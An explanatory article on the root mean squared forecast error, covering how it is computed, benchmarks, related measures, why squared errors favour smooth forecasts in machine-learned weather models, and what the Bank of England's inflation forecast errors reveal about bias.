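# Root mean squared forecast error: what it measures and what it misses

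## What a root mean squared forecast error is

The root mean squared error (RMSE) of a set of forecasts is the square root of the average of their squared errors. Economists and statisticians use it to summarize a forecaster's record in one number, in the same units as the thing forecast. For example, if the forecasts are of inflation in percent, the RMSE is in percentage points. A lower RMSE means greater accuracy by this measure. Some authors write RMSFE, with an F for "forecast", to make clear that the errors come from forecasts and not from the fit of a model to past data.

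Central banks routinely publish this measure. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) gives RMSEs for the Bank's forecasts of inflation, economic growth, wages and unemployment up to three years ahead, and describes the RMSE as the size of a typical forecast error. That is a fair first reading, though squaring gives large errors extra weight.

### Forecast errors, origins and horizons

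A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. With y for the outcome and f for the forecast,

e = y − f

A positive error therefore means that the outcome was above the forecast (an underprediction), and a negative error means an overprediction. *Error measures*, a textbook chapter on demand forecasting, instead subtracts the outcome from the forecast, so that forecasting too much gives a positive error. It describes this order as more intuitive but notes that many forecasters do the opposite. The order doesn't affect the RMSE, since +2 and −2 have the same square, but it flips the sign of any plain average of errors. If a forecaster's average error is reported as +0.3, readers need to know which order was used to tell whether the forecasts were too high or too low on average.

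Each forecast also has an origin and a horizon. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) defines the origin as the last known data point before the forecast begins, and the horizon as the length of time into the future that the forecast covers. Institutions count horizons slightly differently. At the Bank of England, horizon zero is the quarter in which the forecast is published, for which no official figure exists yet, according to *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the Bank's evaluation.

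For example, their data show that in November 2021 the Bank forecast consumer price inflation of 3.40% for the last quarter of 2022, four quarters ahead. Inflation in that quarter was 10.78%, so the forecast was too low and the error was +7.38 percentage points. In August 2022, one quarter ahead, the Bank forecast 13.10% for the same quarter, which was too high, and the error was −2.32 percentage points.

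Evaluators normally compute a separate RMSE for each horizon, because forecasting next quarter and forecasting three years out are different tasks. For the Bank's inflation forecasts over 2015–25, the RMSE was 0.2 points for the current quarter, 2.4 at one year, 3.3 at two years and 3.4 at three. An average across all horizons would depend heavily on how many long-range forecasts it included.

Statistical offices revise figures such as GDP for years, so a forecast's error can depend on which published figure counts as the outcome. Abiry and colleagues use the figure published 13 quarters after the quarter being forecast, or the latest available if that one does not exist yet. The Bank of England found that its GDP forecasts looked more accurate against first releases than against the revised data.

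### Why the errors must come from new data

Fitting a model means choosing its parameters so that it matches past data closely. The differences between the model and those data are called residuals, and they are a poor guide to the model's errors on data not used in the fitting. As Hyndman and Athanasopoulos (2018) point out in *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of their forecasting textbook, a model with enough parameters can always fit perfectly. A polynomial with ten coefficients fitted to ten quarters of inflation data will pass through every point. Its residuals will have an RMSE of zero, but its forecast for the eleventh quarter may be very inaccurate.

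Forecasters therefore fit the model on one stretch of the series (the training data), forecast the stretch that follows (the test data), and compute the RMSE from the errors on the test data only. These are called "out-of-sample" errors. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos say the test data is typically about 20% of the series and should ideally be at least as long as the longest forecast horizon of interest.

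In a 2000 article, Tashman described the two main ways to run an out-of-sample test. With a fixed origin, the forecaster stops the data at one date and forecasts what comes after it. With a rolling origin, the forecaster repeats this while moving the date forward. For example, the forecaster might fit the model on quarters 1 to 40, forecast quarter 41 and record the error, then add quarter 41 to the data, refit the model, forecast quarter 42, and so on to the end of the series. The rolling version produces many errors at a single horizon, from many starting points, which are needed to calculate an RMSE for that horizon.

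Hyndman and Athanasopoulos ran both calculations on daily values of the Dow Jones share index. Their model, a random walk with drift, forecasts tomorrow's value as today's plus the average past daily change. The RMSE was 22.5 index points for the residuals and 22.7 for rolling one-day-ahead forecasts. The difference is small, but this model has only one parameter to estimate, so it can hardly overfit. A model with dozens of parameters fitted to a short series could show a far larger difference.

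A rolling test is still flawed if a forecast uses information that only became available later. With economic data, this can happen by accident when someone tests a model on today's revised figures, even though forecasters at the time had only the first estimates. Abiry and colleagues guard against this by re-estimating each comparison model at every forecast date from the data as they stood on that date.

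### Square, average, take the root

Given n out-of-sample errors e₁, e₂, …, eₙ at one horizon,

RMSE = √[ (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n ]

The first step is to square each error, which has three effects. It removes the signs, so errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. It changes the units from percentage points to squared percentage points, which are hard to interpret. It also gives large errors more weight, because an error twice as large has a square four times as large. The Bank's miss of +7.38 points for late 2022 was about three times the size of its later miss of −2.32 points, but its square is about ten times as large (54.5 compared with 5.4).

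Averaging then gives every squared error the same weight, 1/n, so that a record of forty quarters can be compared with a record of ten. It also discards the order of the errors, so ten misses in a row give the same result as ten misses of the same sizes scattered over a decade.

Taking the root brings the units back to percentage points. It does not undo the extra weight that squaring gives large errors, because the root comes after the averaging. Taking the root of each squared error before averaging would give the plain average of the error sizes, since the root of e² is e without its sign. The root also leaves rankings unchanged, because a larger average of squares has a larger root.

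### Why the number needs a benchmark

An RMSE of 2.4 percentage points is neither good nor bad in itself. The Bank of England reports that the RMSE of its one-year-ahead inflation forecasts rose from 0.6 points in 2015–19 to 3.7 in 2022–25. Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices in the second period, and the alternative forecasts that the Bank tracks also became less accurate after 2020. The Bank concludes that much of the deterioration came from a more volatile economy and not from specific faults in its methods.

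Similarly, a calm period makes forecasters look more skilled than they are. The economists Stock and Watson observed that the RMSE of naive forecasts of United States inflation fell sharply from the mid-1980s, when inflation became much less volatile, even though those forecasts involved no more skill than before.

The remedy is to compare the forecast with a benchmark, which is a simple forecast of the same series over the same period and at the same horizon. The benchmark's RMSE shows how hard the task was. The most common benchmark is "no change", which uses the last observed value as the forecast for every later period. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, notes that naive forecasts of this sort are often hard to beat consistently. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that no change is the best forecast in theory if each value equals the previous one plus unpredictable noise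 with a mean of zero. Other forecasts can beat it on such a series only by luck. The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecast Error Statistics for the Survey of Professional Forecasters* compares the professionals' record with those of several benchmark models, including no change.

Two forecasts are usually compared by dividing one RMSE by the other. For UK inflation over 2015–25, Abiry and colleagues found that a no-change forecast, which assumes inflation will stay where it is, had an RMSE 1.37 times the Bank's at four quarters ahead. The Bank's RMSE was 2.4 points, so the no-change forecast's was roughly 3.3. Although the Bank's record looks poor compared with its own results for 2015–19, it looks much better compared with the no-change forecast.

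Comparing raw RMSEs across different series can be just as misleading. At one year ahead, the Bank's RMSE was 0.9 points for the unemployment rate and 2.4 for inflation, but unemployment also varied less than inflation in those years, which makes smaller errors likely. A simple autoregressive model, which predicts a variable from its own recent values, did better than the Bank on unemployment (its RMSE was 0.8 times the Bank's) and worse on inflation (1.2 times). The Bank attributes its poor performance on unemployment partly to repeated changes in the end date of the government's pandemic job-support scheme.

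The benchmark also has to be sensible. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos forecast quarterly Australian beer production from 2008 onwards with three simple methods. The RMSE was 62.7 megalitres when they assumed no change, 38.5 when they used the historical average for every quarter, and 14.3 when they repeated the value from the same quarter of the previous year. The last method did best because beer production is strongly seasonal. The historical average would have looked successful if they had compared it only with the no-change forecast.

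### Three related measures and four forecasters

Three other summaries of the same errors often appear beside the RMSE. The mean squared error (MSE) is the RMSE before the last step:

MSE = (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n

It ranks forecasts of one series in the same order as the RMSE does. The mean absolute error (MAE) drops the signs without squaring:

MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

The RMSE is never smaller than the MAE, and the two are equal only when all the errors have the same size. The mean error keeps the signs:

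Mean error = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

Forecasters use the mean error to estimate bias, a systematic tendency to predict too low (a positive mean error) or too high (a negative one). Over a short record, chance alone can push the mean error away from zero, so Abiry and colleagues test whether the difference from zero is statistically significant before they call a forecast biased.

Suppose that four forecasters each predict inflation one quarter ahead, for the same ten quarters. Their errors, in percentage points, are these:

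| Forecaster | Errors over ten quarters | RMSE | MAE | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 ten times | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| B | −1 ten times | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C | +1 five times, −1 five times | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | +0.5 four times, −0.5 five times, +3 once | 1.06 | 0.75 | +0.25 |

Forecaster D made nine errors of size 0.5 and one of +3. The squared errors add up to 9 × 0.5² + 3² = 11.25, so the MSE is 11.25 / 10 = 1.125, and its square root, the RMSE, is 1.06. The absolute errors add up to 9 × 0.5 + 3 = 7.5, so the MAE is 0.75. Four of the 0.5 errors are positive and five are negative, so the signed errors add up to 4 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.5 + 3 = 2.5, and the mean error is +0.25.

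A, B and C have the same RMSE, although A always predicted too low, B always predicted too high and C leaned neither way. A and B tie because RMSE counts a point of underprediction the same as a point of overprediction, even if one would do more harm to someone who acted on the forecast. D came closer than the other three in nine of the ten quarters but has the worst RMSE because of a large error in the remaining quarter.

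## Why forecasters use squared errors

Forecaster D has the worst RMSE of the four but the best MAE, so who ranks first can depend on whether we square the errors or only drop their signs. The MAE is easier to explain, so squaring needs a justification. The main one is about which number a forecaster should report to get the best expected score.

### The mean and the median

Suppose a forecaster has to publish a single number for next year's inflation. Given everything the forecaster knows today, inflation is equally likely to be 1%, 2% or 6%. The average of these outcomes, 3%, is the conditional mean ("conditional" because it depends on what the forecaster knows). The median, which has as much probability above it as below it, is 2%.

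Write Y for the uncertain outcome, μ for its conditional mean and f for the forecast. E[…] stands for the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The error Y − f is the sum of (Y − μ) and (μ − f), so its expected square is

E[(Y − f)²] = E[(Y − μ)²] + 2(μ − f) × E[Y − μ] + (μ − f)²

The middle term is zero, because outcomes differ from their own mean by zero on average. That leaves

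E[(Y − f)²] = E[(Y − μ)²] + (μ − f)²

The forecaster can't change the first term, which is the variance of the outcome. The second term is zero if the forecast equals the mean and positive otherwise, so the mean has the lowest expected squared error. In the example, a forecast of 3% has an expected squared error of (4 + 1 + 9) / 3 = 4.67. For a forecast of 2% it is (1 + 0 + 16) / 3 = 5.67, which is higher by 1, the squared distance between 2 and 3.

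For absolute errors, consider what happens when the forecaster raises f by a small amount d. The error grows by d if the outcome is below the forecast and shrinks by d if it is above. The expected absolute error therefore changes by

d × [P(Y < f) − P(Y > f)]

where P is a probability. Raising the forecast helps as long as the outcome is more likely to be above it than below it, and hurts once the reverse is true. The lowest point is the median. In the example, the expected absolute error is 1.67 for a forecast of 2% and 2.00 for a forecast of 3%.

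If the possible outcomes are symmetric around their center, the mean and the median are equal, so a forecaster should report the same number whichever measure is used. The mean and the median differ when the distribution is skewed, as it is here, where the 6% outcome pulls up the mean but not the median.

Statisticians have a general term for this matching of measures to quantities. A loss function is a rule that gives the cost of each possible forecast error. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls a loss function S "consistent" for a quantity such as the mean if reporting that quantity always gives the lowest expected loss:

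E[S(t, Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)]

Here t is the requested quantity and x is any other forecast. Squared error is consistent for the mean, and absolute error is consistent for the median. Squared error is not the only choice for the mean. Under mild conditions, the loss functions consistent for the mean are those of the form

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

where φ is any convex (upward-curving) function and φ′ is its slope. Setting φ(x) = x² gives (y − x)², the squared error. Other choices of φ can rank the same forecasts differently. Some quantities have no suitable loss function at all. Gneiting's example is conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure of financial risk that averages the losses in the worst cases.

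### A volatile asset and three forecasters

To show what can go wrong when the loss function and the forecast don't match, Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. Each value Yₜ is the square of a random draw Zₜ from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σₜ²:

Yₜ = Zₜ², where σₜ² = 0.20 Zₜ₋₁² + 0.75 σₜ₋₁² + 0.05

A large draw raises the next day's variance, and the effect fades gradually, so the series has calm and turbulent spells. The variance averages 1 in the long run. Since the mean of Zₜ² is σₜ², the asset value also averages 1.

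Three forecasters predict each value one day ahead. The "statistician" knows the formula and the current variance, and reports the true conditional mean, σₜ². The "optimist" predicts 5 every day, and the "pessimist" predicts 0.05. Gneiting scored all three with four common measures, where lower is better: squared error, absolute error, absolute percentage error (the absolute error divided by the outcome), and relative error (the absolute error divided by the forecast).

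| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |

The statistician clearly wins on squared error, with an RMSE of 2.25, compared with 4.77 for the optimist and 2.76 for the pessimist. But the pessimist, who never looks at the data, narrowly wins on absolute error, and the optimist wins on relative error.

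This happens because the distribution of a squared normal draw is heavily skewed, with mostly small values and a few very large ones. The mean is σₜ² but the median is 0.455σₜ², and the outcome falls below the mean on about 68% of days. On a day when the variance is 1, the statistician forecasts 1 and the pessimist 0.05, while the best forecast under absolute error is 0.455. The two forecasters are a similar distance from 0.455, on opposite sides, and their expected absolute errors are almost equal.

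One of the other two columns divides each error by the outcome. Outcomes close to zero then produce very large percentage errors, which are smallest for forecasts that are also close to zero. The other column divides by the forecast, which has the opposite effect because it shrinks the optimist's errors to a fifth of their size and makes the pessimist's twenty times larger.

Gneiting then added a fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", who knows as much as the statistician but also learns in advance which measure will apply. He reports the mean under squared error, as she does, and gets the same 5.07. He reports the median, 0.455σₜ², under absolute error and scores 0.86, well ahead of the pessimist. He also has the best score on the other two measures, with 1.00 for absolute percentage error, where he forecasts almost zero, and 0.75 for relative error, where he forecasts 2.366σₜ². So absolute error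 can be used to distinguish a knowledgeable forecaster from an ignorant one. The statistician lost because she reported a mean and the evaluator used a measure suited to medians.

This matters for surveys that ask forecasters for a "best prediction". Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who pointed out in 2009 that such surveys leave "best" undefined. Some forecasters may report their mean, some their median and some their mode (the single most likely value). Others may shade their answers because an error in one direction would be worse for them. In an RMSE comparison, a well-judged median then ranks below an equally well-judged mean, although the two forecasters may have the same beliefs about the future.

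As a remedy, Gneiting proposes that the evaluator either tell forecasters the loss function beforehand or name the quantity wanted and score it with a consistent loss function. *Operational Research* (2023), an overview of that field, cites work by Kolassa to argue that scoring one set of forecasts on many measures makes little sense, since different forecasts minimize different measures. This objection is strongest for skewed quantities such as asset volatility, and much weaker where the mean and the median are nearly equal.

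### Normal errors and the most likely model

A second theoretical argument for squared errors starts from the distribution of the errors. Hodson (2022) sets it out for earth scientists in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*. The likelihood of a model is the probability, or for continuous data the probability density, that the model assigns to the observed data. If two models are otherwise equally plausible, the one with the higher likelihood is better supported.

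Suppose that a model's errors are independent of one another and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The density of each error e is then proportional to exp(−e² / 2σ²). Multiplying the densities of all n errors gives the likelihood L, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log L = −n log σ − (n/2) log 2π − (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / 2σ²

For a given σ, only the last term depends on the forecasts. The likelihood rises as the sum of squared errors falls, so the model with the lowest MSE has the highest likelihood.

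The Laplace distribution leads to the MAE instead. It has a sharper peak than the normal and fatter tails, with a density proportional to exp(−|e| / b), where b sets the spread. The same steps give

log L = −n log 2b − (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / b

and the model with the lowest MAE is now the most likely. Hodson gives daily rainfall as a quantity whose forecast errors tend towards this shape.

The two formulas differ most in how they treat large misses. Under the normal distribution, an error of one standard deviation lowers the log-likelihood by 0.5, and an error of three standard deviations lowers it by 4.5, nine times as much. Under the Laplace distribution, tripling an error only triples the reduction. Squaring is therefore appropriate if large misses are as rare as the normal distribution implies. The dispute over which measure is better goes back more than two centuries, and Hodson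 concludes that neither is better in general.

Economic forecast errors often violate these assumptions. Four-quarter-ahead forecasts made in successive quarters cover overlapping periods, so one oil shock can cause errors in several consecutive forecasts, and those errors are not independent. The spread of the errors also changes over time. The Bank of England's one-year inflation RMSE was about six times as high in 2022–25 as in 2015–19. The argument from the mean is more robust because it assumes only that the forecaster is trying to report the mean, not that the errors are independent or normally distributed.

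### Units, fitting and computation

Unlike the MSE, the RMSE is in the units of the data, which is an advantage, but the MAE shares it. If the errors are normal and unbiased, the RMSE also estimates their standard deviation, so roughly two-thirds of them should be smaller in magnitude than the RMSE.

A better practical argument is that squared error matches how economists usually fit their models. Ordinary least squares, the standard method for linear models, chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared residuals. In the simplest case the model is a single constant c, and the sum is (y₁ − c)² + … + (yₙ − c)². Setting its derivative to zero gives c = (y₁ + … + yₙ) / n, the average of the data. With more predictors, the same step produces a set of linear equations that a computer can solve directly. Minimizing absolute errors generally has no such formula and requires an iterative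 search. An economist who fits by least squares and evaluates by RMSE uses the same criterion for both. Evaluating the same model by MAE would treat its estimates of the mean as estimates of the median.

Neural networks have no direct solution under either measure. Developers train them by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss. The slope of e² is 2e, so the corrections shrink as the error does. The slope of |e| is +1 or −1 however small the error, and it jumps from one to the other at zero. *Diffusion Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2025), a survey of one family of such models, gives compatibility with gradient-based learning as one reason the MSE and its variants are widely used. Developers also train on absolute error, so this is more a convenience than a decisive advantage.

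### How common the measure is

Gneiting examined the 2008 volumes of twelve leading journals in forecasting, statistics, econometrics and meteorology. He found 208 papers that summarized forecasting performance as an average score or a simple transformation of one, such as the RMSE. Of these, 177 (85%) used squared error, 51 used absolute error and 17 used absolute percentage error, with some papers using more than one measure. Squared error was especially common in meteorology (58 of 63 papers in *Monthly Weather Review*) and less so in the *International Journal of Forecasting* (21 of 32).

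Squared error is less common in business. Gneiting collected four surveys of practitioners, in which the share using squared error was 27% in 1982, 10% in 1995, 6% in 2006 and 9% in 2007. The share using absolute percentage error rose from 9% in the first survey to between 44% and 52% in the later three. He suggests that percentage errors suit businesses because businesses mostly forecast demand, sales or costs, which are never negative.

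The apparent fall after 1982 may be partly due to the wording of the surveys. In *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong and Collopy (1992) report that the 1982 survey asked 145 experts which measure they preferred for drawing general conclusions about forecasting methods. This differs from asking which measure a company uses to check its sales forecasts. Practitioners in that survey chose the RMSE more often than any other measure, and academics preferred it even more strongly.

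Newer evidence comes from individual fields, and it varies. *Meta-Regression Analysis of Errors in Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting* (2023) found that 77.2% of the studies it reviewed reported mean absolute percentage error and only 12.7% reported a normalized RMSE, which is an RMSE divided by a measure of the data's scale. It excluded ordinary RMSEs because they aren't comparable between power systems of different sizes. *Measurement of Economic Forecast Accuracy* (Buturac, 2021) reviewed 145 studies published from 1991 to 2020 and found that traditional measures, including the RMSE, were still widely used despite many proposed replacements. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026) reports that tables of MSE and MAE still dominate papers on long-range forecasting at the major machine learning conferences.

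### Why good forecasts look too smooth

Targeting the mean has a price. Outcomes vary partly for reasons that forecasters can foresee and partly for reasons that they can't, and the conditional mean moves only with the foreseeable part. If μ now changes from one forecast date to the next, the variance of the outcomes is

Var(Y) = Var(μ) + E[(Y − μ)²]

The last term is positive unless the forecaster can predict perfectly, so the best forecasts by RMSE vary less than the outcomes do. A chart of good inflation forecasts should look flatter than a chart of actual inflation, and the forecasts will seldom reach the peaks.

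Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give a short proof of how much flatter. Suppose that the outcomes have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The forecasts also have a mean of zero, with standard deviation s and correlation ρ with the outcomes. The expected squared error is

MSE = s² + 1 − 2sρ

which is lowest when s = ρ. If the correlation is 0.6, for example, the forecasts should have a standard deviation of only 0.6, which gives an RMSE of 0.80. Forecasts that varied as much as the outcomes would have an RMSE of 0.89, even though they contained exactly the same information (multiplying each of them by 0.6 would turn one set into the other). With a correlation below 0.5, a forecaster who predicted the long-run average every time would beat one whose forecasts had realistic swings.

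The forecasts with the best RMSE predict extremes much less often than they occur. If everything in this example is normally distributed, the outcome exceeds +2 about 2.3% of the time, but these forecasts exceed +2 only about 0.04% of the time, or roughly one-fiftieth as often.

Uncertainty about location has a similar effect. Suppose that a storm will raise wind speeds by 20 meters per second in one of two neighboring towns, with equal odds. A forecaster who predicts the full increase in one town has a half chance of being exactly right. If the storm hits the other town, the forecast is off by 20 in both towns, which meteorologists call the "double penalty". The expected total of squared errors is ½ × (400 + 400) = 400, the same as for predicting no storm at all. Predicting an increase of 10 in both towns gives only 100 + 100 = 200, so it is the best forecast by RMSE even though that outcome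 can't happen.

The double penalty is worst for small features, because a small displacement is enough to make them miss their true position entirely. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) estimates that a 50 km displacement causes about 1,600 times as much squared error for a thunderstorm system as for a planet-scale wave of the same strength.

### Machine-learned weather models

Machine-learned weather models show these effects. They predict the weather from patterns in decades of past data, whereas traditional models simulate the physics of the atmosphere. Developers have typically trained the single-forecast versions to minimize squared or absolute errors. GraphCast, a prominent example, makes forecasts on a grid with points a quarter of a degree apart, or about 28 km at the equator. But Subich and colleagues found that its five-day forecasts were already missing a quarter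 of the atmosphere's natural variability at wavelengths of about 1,250 km. During training, a smaller version of the model first learned to smooth fine detail and only later, and partially, to predict it.

They then changed the loss function. Squared error can be split into a part from features of the wrong strength and a part from features in the wrong place. With ordinary squared error, a model can reduce the second part by weakening its features. The modified loss removes this advantage. After further training with it, GraphCast kept the fine detail in its forecasts, and the team put the effective resolution at 160 km. That figure marks where the forecasts began to show too much variation, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 1,250 km. Five-day forecasts from both versions placed Hurricane Ian in 2022 within about 125 km of its true position, but the original version made the storm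 far too weak.

An overall RMSE can hide the smoothing. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast and two other machine-learned models with HRES, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' high-resolution physics-based model. Over all land areas in 2020, the machine-learned models generally had lower RMSEs than HRES for temperature and wind, except for one model's temperature forecasts. But when the weather broke a local record for heat, cold or wind, HRES was more accurate at almost all lead times. The machine-learned models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and the underestimate grew as the weather exceeded the old record by a wider margin.

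The team concluded that the models struggle to extrapolate beyond their training data. But Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that smoothing towards the mean would produce the same pattern. HRES is a single simulation of how the weather might develop, so it doesn't tend to average away extremes. In their data, its forecast was higher than the average of the European Centre's own set of physics-based simulations in more than 80% of heat records. Averaging therefore creates a large gap on record days even between forecasts based on the same kind of physics.

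Selecting only the record days also hides false alarms. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), one of whom was lead author on the study of records, counted both missed records and false alarms for 2022. HRES missed 47% of heat records, while three machine-learned models missed 70% to 82%. But HRES predicted about 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred, and 65% of those predictions were false alarms. The machine-learned models predicted only 0.4 to 0.6 times as many as occurred, and 29% to 50% of their predictions were false alarms. Neither kind of forecast suits everyone. The smoother machine-learned forecasts, however low their overall RMSE, would be a poor choice for a user who has to prepare for any plausible record.

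Smoothing also varies across models. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Weather Models in Reproducing Mesoscale Tornado-Favorable Convective Environments* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested three machine-learned models on the conditions around ten strong tornadoes in Oklahoma, one to seven days ahead. The forecasts lost extreme values as the lead time grew, but one model, FuXi, overstated the size of several heat and moisture indicators. Whether a model understates or overstates extremes therefore needs to be checked case by case.

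Forecasters can avoid the trade-off by publishing probabilities instead of a single number. Wessel and colleagues tested two machine-learned systems that produce many possible forecasts for each day. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records in 2022 were hotter than every one of the European Centre's physics-based simulations. For WeatherNext 2, one of the machine-learned systems, the share was 9% to 17%. Its probabilities of a record three days ahead also scored 24% better than the physics-based system's on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the record fell and 0 if it didn't. The expected score is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability, so squaring no longer penalizes a warning of a rare event.

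## What the measure hides about overprediction and underprediction

Ten errors of size 1 give an RMSE of 1 under all 1,024 possible combinations of plus and minus signs. Forecaster A has ten errors of +1, forecaster B has ten of −1, and forecaster C has five of each. Someone who sees only the RMSE can't tell that A and B could improve by adding a constant to all their forecasts, while C couldn't.

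Bias counts towards the RMSE and accounts for all of A's score. But the RMSE combines bias with scatter, so the total doesn't show how much came from each, or whether the forecasts were too high or too low on average.

### Bias and scatter

Call the mean error m. Each error equals m plus its deviation from m, so its square is

eᵢ² = m² + 2m(eᵢ − m) + (eᵢ − m)²

Averaging over all the errors removes the middle term, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The average of the last term is the variance of the errors, s². That leaves

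MSE = m² + s²

The squared RMSE is the sum of m², the square of the mean error, and s², the variance of the errors. For A and B, m² is 1 and s² is 0. For C, m² is 0 and s² is 1. Forecaster D, with nine small errors and one of +3, has an m² of 0.0625 and an s² of 1.0625, so almost all of D's squared RMSE comes from scatter.

A moderate bias raises the RMSE only slightly. If the errors have standard deviation s and a mean of 0.5s, the RMSE is s × √1.25 = 1.118s, about 12% higher than with no bias. The RMSE of 40 independent, normally distributed errors typically varies by about 11% through chance, so that increase would not stand out. The same bias is easy to detect in the mean error. Over 40 independent forecasts, the standard error of the mean (its typical chance variation) is s/√40, or 0.158s. The t-statistic is therefore 0.5/0.158 = 3.2, and economists usually treat values above about 2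 as unlikely to be chance.

| Mean error, in standard deviations | Increase in RMSE | t-statistic, 40 independent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 3% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 41% | 6.3 |
| 2 | 124% | 12.6 |

### What a correction would gain

If A had added 1 point to every forecast, its RMSE would have fallen from 1 to 0. B could have achieved the same by subtracting 1. If C adds a constant c, half of its errors become 1 − c and the other half −1 − c, which gives an MSE of 1 + c², so any nonzero shift makes C's forecasts worse. D would gain very little, since adding its mean error of 0.25 to each forecast would only cut the RMSE from 1.06 to 1.03.

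These corrections use hindsight. In practice, a forecaster has to estimate the bias from past errors. Suppose the true bias is b, the errors scatter around it with standard deviation σ, and the forecaster averages n independent past errors to estimate it. The expected squared error of the next forecast is σ² + b² without the correction and σ² + σ²/n with it. The correction therefore lowers the expected squared error only if the magnitude of the bias is larger than σ/√n, the standard error of the estimate.

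Correcting for a past bias also helps only if the bias lasts. The Bank of England's two-year-ahead forecasts of wage growth were too high by 0.8 points on average in 2015–19. In 2022–25 they were too low by 3.1 points on average, with an RMSE of 3.4. If the Bank had corrected for the earlier bias by lowering every later forecast by 0.8 points, the 2022–25 forecasts would have been too low by 3.9 points on average, and the RMSE would have risen to about 4.1.

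### The Bank of England's inflation forecasts

The Bank's 2026 evaluation gives both the RMSE and the mean error of its inflation forecasts before and after the surge. The last two columns of the table below follow from the published figures through MSE = m² + s².

| Period | Horizon | RMSE | Mean error | Standard deviation of errors | Share of MSE due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–19 | 1 year | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 3% |
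| 2015–19 | 2 years | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.6 | 3% |
| 2015–19 | 3 years | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 4% |
| 2022–25 | 1 year | 3.7 | +1.9 | 3.2 | 26% |
| 2022–25 | 2 years | 4.9 | +3.9 | 3.0 | 63% |
| 2022–25 | 3 years | 4.8 | +3.8 | 2.9 | 63% |

The RMSE in 2022–25 was much higher for the two-year forecasts than for the one-year forecasts, as one might expect of a longer horizon. The whole increase came from a larger mean error, since the scatter was about 3 points at all three horizons.

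A mean error of +3.9 doesn't prove that the Bank's methods were at fault. If several large shocks all push inflation up, even good forecasts will be too low on average. A simple autoregressive model had mean errors of +3.3, +3.9 and +4.0 at the same three horizons, so it did no better. When Bank staff reran the August 2021 forecast with the energy prices that actually followed, about half of the 8.2-point error for late 2022 disappeared. *The 2021-24 inflation surge through the lens of the ECB-BASE model* (Angelini, Darracq Paries and Zimic, 2025) reports that euro area inflation projections were off by 8 points by the end of 2022, and that unexpected energy and food prices accounted for about 70% of that error.

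Energy explains the later errors less well. Wholesale energy prices fell faster than the Bank assumed in its forecasts from November 2021 to August 2022, which should have pulled inflation below those forecasts two years on. The Bank thinks that higher prices probably fed into wages and back into prices, and that wage and price setting may have changed more permanently.

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, accept that some of the shocks were unpredictable but argue that the Bank also reacted too slowly. The Bank's one-step-ahead errors were large, growing and of the same sign, and Castle, Doornik and Hendry show that a run of such errors contains enough information to estimate a change in trend. The RMSE alone would not show that the errors were growing or had the same sign.

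### Testing the mean error

The t-statistic of 3.2 above assumed independent errors, but the errors of overlapping forecasts are correlated. Suppose that each four-quarter-ahead error is the sum of four independent quarterly surprises of equal typical size. Errors one, two and three quarters apart then have correlations of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, and the variance of the mean error is approximately

(s²/n) × [1 + 2 × (0.75 + 0.50 + 0.25)] = 4s²/n

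The standard error doubles and the t-statistic falls to 1.6. For detecting bias, 40 such forecasts provide only about as much information as 10 independent ones. Evaluators can estimate the correlations from the errors rather than assume a particular pattern. *Learning from forecast errors* does this with a test that allows for correlation between quarterly errors no further apart than the forecast horizon.

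The correction matters for the Bank's inflation forecasts. Coroneo reports that the four-quarter-ahead forecasts for the 20 quarters of 2019–23 had a mean error of +1.36 and a standard deviation of 3.09. Treating the errors as independent gives a t-statistic of about 2.0. But neighboring errors had a correlation of 0.82, and errors four quarters apart had almost none (−0.03), close to the pattern above. Doubling the standard error reduces the t-statistic to about 1, so the errors from these five years don't establish a bias at that horizon.

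Even the corrected standard errors are unreliable in short samples. When Coroneo compares forecasts over the same 20 quarters, she requires a test statistic of 2.57 instead of the usual 1.96. The Bank had only five three-year-ahead errors to use in judging its inflation forecasts made since August 2021.

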